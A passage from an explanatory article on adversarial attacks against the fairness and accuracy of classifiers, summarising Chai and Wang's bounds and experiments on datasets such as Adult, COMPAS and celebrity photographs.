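|---|---|---|
| Group A, would repay | lowers scores | raises scores |
| Group A, would default | raises scores | raises scores |
| Group B, would repay | lowers scores | lowers scores |
| Group B, would default | raises scores | lowers scores |

The two attacks are the same for defaulters in Group A and reliable borrowers in Group B, so training against one protects these applicants from the other. For everyone else, the attacks push in opposite directions, so Chai and Wang also assume that the model's gradient doesn't change abruptly between similar inputs. This lets them relate the model's robustness for a person in one group to its robustness for a similar person in the other.

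How much this guarantees depends on how similar the two people are. The bound that runs from robust fairness to robust accuracy contains the term

$$\sqrt{n}\,\alpha K\sum_{t=1}^{T}d_t$$

where $n$ is the number of features, $\alpha$ is the size of each attack step, $T$ is the number of steps, $K$ limits how quickly the gradient can change, and $d_t$ is the distance between the two people at each step. With 100 features, ten steps of 0.01, $K=1$ and a constant distance of 0.5, the term is 0.5. Scores run from 0 to 1, so the bound would allow a very large change. The bound that runs from robust accuracy to robust fairness has a similar term, which gets larger when the model's score is low. If the two groups have few similar members, neither bound says much.

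In experiments on four datasets, including Adult and COMPAS, Chai and Wang found that ordinary fairness methods gave little protection against attacks on fairness. On a set of celebrity photographs, a small perturbation widened the gap in true-positive rates between young and old people from 0.03 to 0.86. Adversarial training against attacks on accuracy slowed the growth of such gaps, and combining it with a fairness method worked better. In the later conference version, *On the Alignment between Fairness and Accuracy*, Chai, Jang and colleagues (2025) likewise conclude that making either accuracy or fairness more robust also makes the other more robust.

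The benefit concerns how much an attack can add to a gap. Chai and Wang show that, when one measures the gap in average scores,

$$\text{gap under attack}\;\le\;\text{present gap}+\text{average change in Group A}+\text{average change in Group B}$$

Adversarial training reduces the last two terms, and Chai and Wang add a separate fairness method to reduce the first. Rivas and Frank's logistic model fits this description, although they counted decisions instead of averaging scores. After adversarial training alone, its gap under attack was 19.2 points, and 18.5 of those points were present before the attack.
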